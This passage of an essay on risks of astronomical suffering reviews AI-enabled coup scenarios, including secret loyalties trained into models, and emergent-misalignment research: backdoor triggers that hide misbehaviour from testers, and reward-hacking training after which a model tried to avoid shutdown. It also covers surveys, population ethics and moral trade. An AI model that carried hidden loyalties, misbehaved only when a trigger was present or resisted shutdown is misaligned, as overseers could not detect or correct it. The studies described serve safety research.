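But the GPT-2 error was obvious from the output, and the researchers could fix it and start again. A catastrophic version would have to go undetected in testing, in a system that people could not correct afterwards. Such a plain reversal seems unlikely to get that far. A subtler mistake, which looks like success in every situation the designers think to test, is more plausible but harder to illustrate from experience. The scenario also assumes that the AI has a fairly definite goal and keeps it. If developers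 can keep correcting their systems, a near miss is just a fault in an early version. Intelligence alone wouldn't correct the mistake, because an AI could fully understand what its designers meant and still be motivated by what they actually put in.

DiGiovanni argues that aligning AI with human intentions is neither necessary nor sufficient for preventing s-risks. Many misaligned systems would have no reason to create suffering, and a perfectly obedient system will do terrible things if ordered to.

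### Rulers who use AI to stay in power

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann examined such people in a 2020 essay on reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors. By malevolence they mean narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends), traits that psychologists often find together. They point to Hitler, Stalin and Mao as leaders who appear to have had such traits and caused suffering on a vast scale. People like this may be overrepresented among dictators, since they want power badly and will do things to get it that would repel most competitors. The diagnoses come from biographies rather than clinical examination, and how much of the harm was due to a leader's personality, as opposed to ideology or circumstances, is disputed. Still, the history of the twentieth century strongly suggests that it mattered who was in charge.

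Every tyrant so far has needed other people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can leak plans, and workers can strike. AI could remove this check by doing the jobs of all three. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group might use this to seize power.

- A head of state or company could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. If enough of the army and the civil service consisted of such systems, an illegal order would meet no resistance.
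- Someone with access to the training process could give AI systems a secret loyalty. Governments and firms would then adopt the systems in good faith, and the hidden loyalty could pass from each generation to the next as AIs help to build their successors.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems for planning, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design, and use that lead before anyone else caught up.

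To turn a coup of this kind into a lasting dystopia, the ruler would also have to defeat or absorb rival states and lock in the regime so that it survived the ruler's death. Even then, the result might not be an s-risk, meaning extreme suffering on a cosmic scale. Many dictators mainly want wealth, safety and flattery, and a ruler with astronomical resources could have all of these without tormenting anyone. Oppression that lasts for ages is therefore more likely than an s-risk. An s-risk becomes more likely if the ruler enjoys cruelty and digital minds can suffer, because a sadist with enough computers could create victims as well as capture them, and would no longer need prisons or guards.

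In later work, Althaus examines ideological fanaticism, which is unrelated to the problem of tiny probabilities that philosophers also call fanaticism. An ideological fanatic is certain of a doctrine, divides the world into good and evil, and accepts extreme violence for the good side. Fanatics may be kind to friends and free of personal greed, so a test for sadism or psychopathy could miss them. They are in some respects more dangerous than a selfish tyrant. A selfish ruler can be content with one planet and will often bargain, but someone who believes that unbelievers deserve endless punishment has a motive to punish them everywhere and to make sure that no later generation can change its mind. Doctrines also attract followers, which personal cruelty rarely does.

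Human resistance can stop this process, most easily at the beginning. Until the loyal AI systems exist, a plotter depends on engineers who might refuse, talk or quit. Rival companies and governments may have systems of similar strength, and auditors may find a hidden loyalty before the system is widely used. The evidence for this route is better than for the others in that every element except the AI has occurred many times. But the claim that AI would make such a regime permanent rests only on arguments about what future systems could do.

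### Spite and cruelty in the AI systems themselves

An AI could act cruelly without being told to if it already has cruel dispositions. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies what it calls malicious propensities in language models, with spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness as its main examples. It thinks about them in terms of personas, which are bundles of correlated traits that a model displays and that help predict how it behaves in new situations. Just as people expect a rude, boastful stranger to be a bad loser, a model that shows one unpleasant trait may also have others that nobody trained into it.

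Language models could learn malevolent traits from the many villains in the human writing they are trained on. Competitive training could also produce spite. Suppose two players divide 10 points. An agent that wants as many points as possible and an agent that wants to beat its rival by as much as possible will make the same moves, because every point one player gains is a point the other loses. Training on such games therefore can't distinguish between the two motives. They lead to different behavior if the agent can choose between 5 points for each player and 4 points for itself with 0 for its rival. A self-interested agent takes the first option, while a spiteful one gives up a point to leave its rival with nothing.

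According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its staff have tested whether models become spiteful when they learn from rewards (reinforcement learning) in games where one player's gain is another's loss. They had not published the results when the review appeared. Most of the public evidence concerns emergent misalignment, a broader phenomenon in which a model trained to behave badly in one narrow area starts behaving badly in many others.

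In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues, including collaborators from the Center on Long-Term Risk, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw without disclosing it. The researchers then asked the model about things unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. Some of the misaligned answers said that AIs should enslave humans.

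In a control experiment, the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, and the effect disappeared even though the code was just as flawed. The effect seems to depend on what kind of character would give such an answer in that situation. The researchers also trained a version that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so someone testing the model without the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

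Other kinds of bad training data besides insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up from OpenAI, trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Every set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, and more so than insecure code had. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. According to the literature review in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), other researchers have found the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and could produce it by training a tiny add-on to the model.

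*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Two further studies that the Center on Long-Term Risk counts among its 2025 contributions suggest that training examples can be dangerous without being plainly harmful. One study trained GPT-4.1 on over a thousand examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The tasks were harmless, but the trained model talked about setting up a dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down. The other, a case study, found some misalignment after training on examples that contained unpopular aesthetic preferences but no misbehavior.

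In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside four openly available models. They separated each model's internal activity into recognizable features and compared these before and after harmful fine-tuning. The training had strengthened features connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those connected with safety and with being an assistant. When the researchers strengthened single features in a well-behaved model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned, and adjusting them in a misaligned model brought it almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The study is good evidence that personas correspond to something real inside the model, because changing the features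 changed the model's behavior in both directions.

Bad examples may make a model misbehave on unrelated questions even without extra training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight examples of risky financial or sporting advice into the prompt and then asked unrelated questions. The main test model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.1 was also susceptible. To check that the effect was broad, the researchers also scored the answers without any question close to finance, physical danger, medicine or crime, which left 35 of the 64 questions. Harmful content was not sufficient by itself to produce the effect, and how the prompt presented the examples also mattered.

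All of these experiments show traits in what models write, such as text about enslaving humanity, rather than in attempts to act on it. The researchers also chose the training data and many of the questions to bring the problem out. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that the misalignment is broad but varies widely between questions. It is also fairly easy to reverse, since the OpenAI team restored good behavior with a few hundred harmless examples.

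Most of the tests also don't measure spite or sadism. Bad investment advice could come from carelessness, and a wish to rule the world could come from ordinary ambition. A test for spite would have to offer the model a choice like the one between 5 points each and 4 points against 0, and see whether it gives up a point to hurt the other side. To produce a dystopian future, a malicious disposition would then have to survive the developer's later training and safety checks, belong to a system that can take control or is given it, and persist as that system changes. The experiments make the first step credible by showing that developers can accidentally create a malicious persona from data that look fairly innocent, but they provide little evidence about the later steps.

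### What experts say about the probabilities

In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. The median estimates for when this will happen were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The survey counted only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, so simpler ones could arrive sooner.

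Participants also rated the total welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first, from 1 for strongly negative to 7 for strongly positive. The median answer was 5 and the average 4.4, both slightly above neutral. One in five participants expected a negative total. That figure is a share of participants, not the probability of an s-risk, and a mildly negative balance after ten years would fall far short of an s-risk. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contained too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

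In a larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years.

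Experts put the chance of a catastrophe from concentration of power at 18% on average, or 11% if governments and organizations take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Of these experts, 23.5% placed it among their three greatest concerns, and only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher. But the category also includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which could be severe without anyone seizing power. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to institutions, such as authoritarian lock-in. An expert who foresaw an expensive but temporary crisis could therefore give the same estimate as one who foresaw permanent dictatorship.

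Risks from many AI systems interacting, such as collusion, conflict and cascading failures, were estimated at 5% to 10% with precautions in place. One participant feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to switch them off. Another thought these interactions mainly make other risks worse.

The study provides much less evidence about the suffering of AIs. Saeri and colleagues asked about AI welfare, but none of the ten kinds of harm on their scale covered harm to an AI system. They told participants to adapt the column on human rights, which participants found difficult. The researchers left the ratings out of their main charts and caution against concluding from the low scores that the issue is unimportant. An average would be hard to interpret anyway, as one expert's comment illustrates. This expert thought it more than 99.999% likely that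 the risk amounts to nothing, but that otherwise humanity might immediately cause suffering many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming.

General surveys of AI researchers don't provide a separate probability for s-risks either. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Depending on the wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A respondent who sees a 10% chance of extinction and no chance of anything worse would give the same answer, 10%, as one who sees a 5% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of a future full of misery. Questions about "extremely bad" outcomes that give extinction as the example have the same problem. Such questions are reasonable for measuring how worried researchers are in general, but they combine the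 two outcomes that matter most for deciding whether to prioritize s-risks.

People who have thought about s-risks for years also disagree about how likely they are. Sotala and Gloor wrote in 2017 that s-risks are about as probable as extinction. DiGiovanni considers the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction. Both claims could be true if most of the probability comes from milder s-risks, but neither is based on a model that others could check.

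No well-founded probability of s-risks exists, and reasonable guesses can differ widely. For the first route, the survey's estimate for the creation of digital minds is 73%. Three more things then have to happen: people or AIs fail to protect these minds, the minds' lives are severely bad, and the situation spreads across space and lasts. If each has a 30% chance given the ones before it, the total is about 2%, or one in 50. If each has a 3% chance, the total is about one in 50,000. There are no past cases from which to estimate these three chances. The total also depends on how much suffering counts as cosmically significant, since a lower threshold would include many more futures. Without knowing the total, a researcher can still argue that one route is more likely than another, or that a certain policy would make one of the steps less likely.

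## Where moral views part: the weight of suffering and the value of survival

Better forecasts would not end the dispute about priorities. Two people can agree on the probability of every scenario and still rank the resulting futures differently, because they disagree about how much suffering a good future may contain. In Ursula Le Guin's short story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, for example, a city's happiness depends on keeping one child locked in a filthy cellar. Most citizens learn about the child and accept the bargain, but a few leave, and no further fact about the city would settle which group is right.

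According to Gloor, people with upside-focused views think their opponents would give up vast numbers of happy lives merely to prevent some suffering, while people with downside-focused views think their opponents accept extreme suffering to get something they want. Neither camp has persuaded the other, so each has to plan for the other to keep working, sometimes toward conflicting goals. This is why proposals for preventing dystopias put so much emphasis on cooperation.

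### Why suffering might count for more

Many people feel there is a strong reason not to have a child who would live in constant agony, but no comparable reason to have a child just because it would be happy. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. Jan Narveson summed up the second half in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." A couple who decide against having a happy child leave nobody worse off, since the child never exists. On this view, filling a galaxy with miserable beings would be a disaster, but leaving it empty would be no loss.

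Neutrality is hard to state consistently, though. Suppose a couple could have no child, a fairly happy child, or the same child with a much happier life. If adding a happy child is exactly neutral, then each of the last two options is as good as having no child. That would make them as good as each other, but the happier life is plainly better. Defenders can reply that "neutral" means something looser than "equally good", or that the value of an option depends on which other options are available, but both replies have odd consequences.

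On lexical views, some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can make up for it. The name comes from the way a dictionary sorts words, where the first letter settles the order and later letters only break ties. Someone with such a view might accept that a good holiday outweighs a toothache but deny that any number of holidays could outweigh a week of torture. The philosopher Simon Knutsson goes further. He denies that positive welfare exists, holds that adding beings never makes things better in itself, and concludes that the best possible population size is zero.

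Prioritarians accept that happiness counts, but think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On this view, moving someone from −100 to −90 on a scale of welfare does more good than moving someone else from +80 to +90. A prioritarian could still approve of a huge civilization with some misery in it. Gloor expects the view to be downside-focused in practice unless it gives only mild extra weight to the worst off.

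Gloor doubts that there is a single correct ranking of populations. He separates what everyone owes to others from the goals that people may choose to adopt. The first part, which he calls "minimal morality", is roughly not harming others and respecting what they want from life. It rules out creating minds that would regret existing, but doesn't require anyone to fill the universe with happy ones. One person may choose that as a life's project, while another may choose to reduce suffering. This keeps the asymmetry without needing a formula for it, but leaves open some of the questions a formula would answer, such as how much risk of creating miserable beings people may take for a future that most of them want.

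### The case for symmetry

Classical utilitarians reply that happiness and suffering of equal intensity cancel out. One reason they give is that we should respect people's own judgements, and many people would accept a painful operation for years of enjoyment afterwards. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, used this point in a 2013 essay against negative utilitarianism, the family of views that put reducing suffering before increasing happiness. If a theory gives suffering more weight than people do in their own lives, it will sometimes favour an outcome that is worse for everyone by their own judgement.

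Ord also argued against lexical views. Suppose pains are ranked from torture down to a mild headache, each only slightly milder than the one before. On a lexical view, the ranking must include a pain that no amount of happiness can outweigh, next to an almost identical pain that some amount can. Defenders can reply that the threshold is vague, just as there is no exact number of hairs below which a man is bald. That reply is less reassuring when so much depends on which side of the threshold a pain falls.

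The appeal to people's own judgements has a weakness too, because a wish to go on living may be poor evidence of a good life. Evolution would favour creatures that wanted to go on living almost regardless of how they felt. Gloor imagines someone engineering minds that feel nothing but agony yet always prefer existing to not existing. If that preference were enough to make their lives good, creating them would not be wrong. But a classical utilitarian can agree that creating them would be terrible, since they have no happiness to outweigh the agony. The example undermines the appeal to preferences without showing that suffering deserves extra weight.

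Most people who compare the worst and best experiences they can imagine find the worst stronger. MacAskill and Assadi give one evolutionary explanation for this, and Gloor gives another. An animal that could give itself unlimited pleasure would stop eating and mating, whereas no animal is tempted to torture itself, so there was more selection pressure to limit pleasure than pain. If either explanation is right, engineered minds might not share the imbalance. Others think relieving agony is urgent in a way that creating joy never is, however intense the joy. Gloor argues for considerable uncertainty because nobody has experienced either extreme.

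There is also no agreed unit for measuring suffering or happiness. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* (Althaus, 2018) describes an imaginary woman, Anna, who would accept one minute of torture only in exchange for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for a single good hour. Judging only by her answer about torture, Anna seems to care mostly about suffering, but her answer about depression suggests she cares mostly about happiness. A statement like "suffering matters ten times as much" therefore means little unless we specify which kinds of suffering and happiness we are comparing.

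### What people say when researchers ask

Althaus proposed measuring these attitudes with two ratios. A person's N-ratio corresponds to w, the weight on suffering in the earlier inequality. Their E-ratio is how much good they expect the future to contain for each unit of bad. Someone with an N-ratio of 100 and an E-ratio of 1,000 regards the future as good on balance and has reason to prevent extinction. If their E-ratio were 10 instead, they would regard the future as bad on balance and have more reason to work on s-risks.

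To estimate N-ratios, he suggested asking people how many inhabitants a utopia would need before they would create it, if 100 other people in the same world had to suffer extremely. He wanted to give a few hundred effective altruists thirty such dilemmas and check whether those who gave high numbers in one also gave high numbers in the others. If they didn't, there might be no general attitude to measure. He conceded that many respondents would make up their numbers, but thought this better than making up an entire strategy.

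*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), the largest study of the general public, reported nine online experiments with 5,776 participants. Three of the experiments asked what percentage of a population would have to be happy for its world to be better than no world at all. The last column below converts the average percentages into ratios.

| How the experiment described people's lives | Share who must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person |
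|---|---|---|
| Like falling in love, or like being tortured | 75.6% | 3.1 |
| Extreme happiness, extreme suffering | 72.0% | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness, extreme suffering | 82.0% | 4.5 |
| Extreme happiness, mild suffering | 61.9% | 1.6 |
| Mild happiness, mild suffering | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| Both mild, with intensities stated to be equal | 61.8% | 1.6 |

The first row comes from an experiment with 474 participants, the middle four from one with 356 and the last from one with 278. Participants in the last experiment had accepted that an hour of the happiness and an hour of the suffering would cancel out for anyone who lived through both. Overall, they still wanted about three happy people for every two unhappy ones. But the most common answer was 51% happy people, and 37% of participants were satisfied with 50% or 51%. The extra weight on suffering therefore seems to come partly from moral judgement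 and partly from imagining the suffering as more intense.

These figures are doubtful as exchange rates between happiness and suffering. The second experiment used a scale on which extreme happiness was +100 and mild suffering −1. Someone adding up the points would approve of a world in which 1% of people were extremely happy and 99% suffered mildly, because 100 is more than 99. Participants asked for 62% to be extremely happy, but many of them may have just wanted most people to be happy, without adding up points.

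Another experiment found no asymmetry. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people to imagine a world of one million people whose lives were neutral, and to rate how adding one more person would change it, from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). Adding an extremely happy person raised the average rating to 5.06, and adding an extremely unhappy one lowered it to 3.08. These two shifts from 4 did not differ significantly in size. The result was the same among 369 other people who imagined adding someone to an empty world or to a world of ten billion. Few people seem to share Narveson's neutrality about making happy people. An earlier study by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues summarize, also suggests this. It described a couple considering another child, and only 15% of respondents thought that the child's possible suffering mattered to the decision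 while its possible happiness did not.

The asymmetry reappeared when 789 people chose between civilizations that differed only in population. Their preference for smaller unhappy civilizations was stronger than their preference for larger happy ones. They favoured 10,000 happy people over 1,000, but one billion happy people over ten billion, even though they had been told that there were several Earth-like planets and no overcrowding. This counts against the view that the public would value a galaxy full of flourishing people in proportion to its population.

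Some of the answers are hard to defend on any moral theory. In an experiment with 482 participants, many preferred a world with 1,000 people in the worst imaginable misery and another 1,000 who were almost as miserable over a world with only the first 1,000, apparently because the extra people raised average welfare. Participants prompted to reflect gave somewhat more weight to total welfare.

People become much more demanding when they have to create the world themselves. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a survey in which participants wanted, on average, roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would push a button to create a new world. In a pilot study that Caviola and colleagues describe, all 14 participants refused to inflict one minute of intense pain on one person to give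 another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. When asked how much pleasure would change their minds, nobody named less than 800 minutes. Settling space also involves creating new worlds, so the Center has some reason to treat this kind of question as the relevant one. But people may be reluctant to press the button because they don't want to create the victims themselves, even if they believe the new world would be good.

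In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, David Reinstein summarized two expert reviews of the 2022 paper, calling it a strong start that needs follow-up. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, was only weakly confident in the finding that adding happy and unhappy people is symmetrical, because he expected the answers to depend on which other populations people could choose. Both camps can find support in the surveys. A ratio of 1.6 is far below the weight of about 100 that Gloor considers clearly downside-focused, but answers to the button question happen to reach that weight. However, these weights compare different things, and no participant could compare anything with the best happiness that technology could achieve.

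### Whether to reduce the risk of extinction

The moral disagreement matters most in practice on the question of human extinction. Nearly everyone wants to prevent it, if only because it would kill everyone alive. But someone who cares about the distant future and gives overriding weight to suffering must also consider that a surviving civilization could spread misery through space.

Gloor examined this conflict in 2018. He set AI aside because an AI that wiped out humanity might settle space itself, so preventing such a takeover doesn't make space settlement much more likely. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics would instead set technology back. After talking to researchers who had studied recovery from disasters, he estimated that about 80–93% of large catastrophes of this kind would only delay space settlement. Some people would probably survive, and their descendants would have a very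 long time to rebuild. A delay of a few thousand years is tiny compared with the billions of years that galaxies last.

He inferred from this that preventing all such catastrophes would make space settlement 10–20% more likely. But the estimate applies only to cases in which a catastrophe would otherwise have happened. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 10%, preventing it raises the probability of settlement by at most about two percentage points.

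Whether prevention increases suffering also depends on how a rebuilt civilization would behave. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe and r the probability of recovery. Let S1 be the suffering to expect if the present civilization continues, and S2 the suffering to expect from a rebuilt one. Preventing the catastrophe then changes expected suffering by

p × (S1 − r × S2).

If r is 80%, prevention reduces suffering if S2 is more than 25% greater than S1. If r is 93%, S2 has to be only about 8% greater. Gloor thought it more likely than not that a rebuilt civilization would do worse, since survivors might inherit harsher values and more hostile politics. But without easily accessible fossil fuels they would develop more slowly, which might spread power more evenly. He tentatively concluded that preventing these catastrophes would be slightly bad for someone concerned only with suffering.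 A modest change in his guess about rebuilt civilizations would reverse this conclusion.

Gloor did not recommend acting on it. He thought downside-focused altruists should not increase extinction risks, because morality includes respect for other people's life goals as well as care for those who suffer, and hardly anyone's goals are compatible with extinction. He suggested that they concentrate on reducing s-risks directly. He also disagreed with Ord's claim that people whose moral views are not based on maximizing good outcomes should give special emphasis to preventing extinction. On such views, causing harm is often worse than failing to create benefits, so Gloor expected people who hold them to oppose extinction but care more about preventing future atrocities than about creating as many good lives as possible.

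Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz took the opposite side in an essay of the same year, arguing that efforts to reduce the risk of extinction have positive expected value. They granted that if today's world were simply extended into space, it is unclear whether the result would be good, because the lives of farmed and wild animals may be so bad. But they argued that powerful future agents will probably care at least somewhat about others, and that more of them will want to create good things than bad ones. Human extinction might also leave suffering elsewhere in the universe that a compassionate civilization could have relieved. They added that much of what prevents extinction, such as better international coordination, also makes the future better if humanity survives.

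DiGiovanni replied in 2021 that the conclusion is far less secure, especially for people who weigh suffering heavily. Good intentions may be more common than bad ones, but if suffering is given enough weight, even a mostly happy future is bad on balance. Gloor considered the hope of relieving suffering elsewhere a minor factor, because space appears to be empty and only a civilization already under compassionate control would attempt a rescue.

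The argument about coordination is stronger because it doesn't depend on the average future being good. A treaty that prevents a nuclear war may also reduce the hostility that would make later conflicts between AI systems more dangerous. But this argument supports only some ways of preventing extinction, and doesn't extend to measures such as building bunkers from which a few survivors could start again. Gloor thought bunkers would increase the danger of s-risks if they had no other effects.

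### Leaving the decision to later generations

People who are unsure which of these moral views is right may favor what looks like the cautious option, keeping humanity alive so that wiser descendants can decide. If those descendants conclude that suffering should come first, they can stay on Earth or settle space very carefully, but extinction would take that choice away. Some effective altruists have argued that this option value makes preventing extinction a top priority even for someone who gives upside-focused views a credence of only 1–20%.

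Gloor replies that descendants who reflect carefully, care about suffering and can still change course are the least likely to create a dystopia. Suppose such people control 30% of the futures in which humanity survives, and those futures contain 2% of all expected suffering. Even if they use their freedom perfectly, their ability to change course prevents only that 2%. The other 98% occurs in futures where a dictator, unchecked market forces or a faulty AI already has control. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is hard to avoid because the option to change course has value only where compassionate people can use it.

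Some option value remains despite the objection. Careful descendants would still have some suffering to prevent, and they may discover something that changes the question, perhaps that failing to help beings elsewhere matters more than anyone now thinks. Gloor also notes that if many people adopted upside-focused views after long reflection, the future would probably be better by the standards of those views than it looks today. He accepts that these points make preventing extinction quite a bit more important, and that they are highly relevant to someone with substantial credence in upside-focused views. But they don't show that altruists can postpone work on s-risks, because the future may be locked in before that reflection happens.

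### The 2025 debate on extinction and better futures

In EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, held on 17–23 March 2025, effective altruists debated whether extra effort does more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by increasing the value of futures in which "we" survive. *Announcing*, the notice that opened the debate, defined "we" as intelligent life originating on Earth. A future in which conscious AIs had killed all humans and were flourishing would therefore count as survival. An immortal dictatorship would also count, so people worried about dystopias and people hoping for utopias were on the same side of the debate.

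That definition accounted for much of the disagreement about probabilities. In the live discussion (Tremlett 2025, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*), one user put the chance of extinction this century far below 1%, since even a disastrous AI takeover would leave AIs behind. MacAskill put the chance of the world passing a point of no return at 1–5%, for instance because a disaster killed humans and most other mammals and no technological species evolved again. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a worldwide pause in AI development, put the chance of extinction at about 90% unless governments enforced a moratorium. He counted replacement by AIs as extinction because he assumed those AIs would probably have no moral importance.

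The philosopher Andreas Mogensen gave a reason to favour preventing extinction that doesn't depend on these figures. Extinction is permanent, whereas improvements in values or institutions may fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill replied that lock-in is more likely than extinction this century, but Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction was at least as likely.

MacAskill also supported his claim that better futures are the more neglected cause by citing the value of a statistical life, which the American government puts at about $10 million when it assesses safety measures. This implies that Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that killed them all by 0.1 percentage points. He expects this latent demand to produce more spending on survival as the dangers become obvious. Other users objected that officials designed the figure for small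 trade-offs in fields such as transport, and that it can't be extrapolated to the end of a country. His conclusion may hold without the figure, since fear of death motivates more people than concern for other galaxies does.

However, MacAskill was uneasy about simply adding up happiness. He imagined a choice between a guaranteed pleasant utopia in the solar system and a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times as large. The gamble has twice the expected happiness, but he still found taking it problematic. Gloor, who joined the discussion, thought the smaller utopia attractive because it gives most existing people what they want, and he didn't want possible future people to outweigh that completely.

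Users voted by placing an icon on a line from "strong disagree" to "strong agree", and each comment also showed whether the commenter had changed position on the line (Tremlett, 2025, *Discussion Thread*). We cannot learn much about effective altruists in general from the votes of people who chose to take part, but their reasons are more informative. Early voters questioned the division itself, because a lot of work, such as preventing an AI takeover, affects both the chance of survival and the quality of what follows. People also kept asking how anyone can improve the future other than by protecting it. Somebody without an answer might work on preventing extinction even while believing that better futures matter more.

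### Acting without knowing which view is right

Many people who have studied these arguments remain unsure. They can study the philosophy further, if that is likely to change their minds, or try to act in a way that takes several views into account. The second approach needs a rule for combining those views, and the choice of rule makes a large difference.

An obvious rule is to multiply each view's estimate of an action's value by the probability that the view is correct. Suppose someone thinks an upside-focused view and a downside-focused view are equally likely to be correct, and is choosing between three projects. The scores below are invented.

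| Project | Upside-focused score | Downside-focused score | Plain average | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing pandemics | 100 | −1 | 49.5 | −0.22 |
| Research on s-risks alone | 10 | 2 | 6 | −0.25 |
| Preventing a reckless AI race | 80 | 1.5 | 40.75 | 0.47 |

The plain average favours preventing pandemics. The downside-focused view barely affects this result because its numbers are so small. Gloor objects to this averaging rule for that reason, and because it gives the most influence to whichever theory has the highest stakes, however eccentric.

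In his doctoral thesis, MacAskill proposed a remedy called variance voting, which rescales the scores so that every view has the same spread across the available options. Here that means subtracting each view's average score and dividing by its standard deviation. Preventing a reckless AI race then comes first, since both views rate it well. But rescaling treats the two views as if they had the same amount at stake, which a committed classical utilitarian would deny, and adding a fourth project could change the order of the first three.

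Another method is to imagine a moral parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its credibility, and the delegates bargain over how to use resources. Gloor gives this method more weight than expected value. He thinks someone completely unsure between upside-focused and downside-focused views should mostly choose projects that are valuable on both, and only rarely one that harms either view without greatly benefiting the other. Projects valuable on both views include AI safety work that takes care to avoid the worst failures, international cooperation, and promoting concern for non-human minds. The delegates could still fund work against pandemics if the benefit on upside-focused views were large enough.

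The projects that both views support may well be ones that prevent bad outcomes. Althaus suspects that almost everyone would consider many more futures terrible than wonderful. This fits DiGiovanni's point that moral views agree more about severe suffering than about what makes a life good. This argument for preventing dystopias first is weaker for mixed futures, in which a small minority suffers and the rest flourish, because there the two views disagree as much as ever about how much weight to give suffering.

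None of these methods work for people who feel certain of their moral views. Someone as sure as Knutsson that happiness cannot make up for suffering has no doubts to hedge against, and neither does a classical utilitarian who is equally sure that it can. They need a different reason to help each other, or even to stop obstructing each other.

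## How groups with different values can gain from compromise

People with opposing moral views may each get more of what they want by making a deal than by fighting. Two children who prefer each other's packed lunches can swap them and both be happier. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) applies the same idea to ethics. A moral trade is an exchange between parties with different moral views that makes the world better according to each party's view. Ord also includes deals in which only one side gains morally, as when a vegetarian pays someone to stop eating meat.

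In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian for the sake of animals. Her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat, because he doesn't think animals matter morally and finds meat a bit more convenient. Neither changes the other's mind, but they agree that he will become a vegetarian if she gives 1% of her income to the poor. Paul accepts a small inconvenience, and a cause he cares about gets several hundred dollars a year. For a modest sum, Victoria roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering.

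People who want opposite things can also trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The two gifts would largely cancel out. Both would rather see the $2,000 go to Oxfam, so they could agree to give it there instead. This trade can benefit both of them even if each thinks their own side's lobbyists are twice as effective as the other's. Each would then expect the two original gifts to help their own side as much as a single $500 gift to it. They should agree to the trade if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own lobbyists.

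*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013), published two years before Ord's article, applies similar reasoning to control of advanced AI. It imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems despite all the suffering in them, and animal welfarists, who would remove most wild habitats to end that suffering. Each side has a 50% chance of building the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) and imposing its values. If each rates defeat at 0 and victory at 100, the race has an expected value of 50 for both. But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of termites. The two sides could therefore agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of every kind. Tomasik supposes that both would rate this compromise at about 60.

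### When a deal is better than a fight

The same reasoning applies to upside-focused and downside-focused groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has a 50% chance of shaping the future alone, and values winning at 1 and losing at 0. They could instead agree on a large, flourishing civilization with strict safeguards against suffering. The upside-focused group rates this at 0.95, because the safeguards use some resources and rule out some projects. The downside-focused group rates it at 0.9, because the safeguards might fail.

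| What happens | Value to the upside-focused group | Value to the downside-focused group |
|---|---|---|
| The upside-focused group wins | 1 | 0 |
| The downside-focused group wins | 0 | 1 |
| They fight at even odds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| They fight at even odds, at a cost of 0.1 each | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| They agree on flourishing with safeguards | 0.95 | 0.9 |

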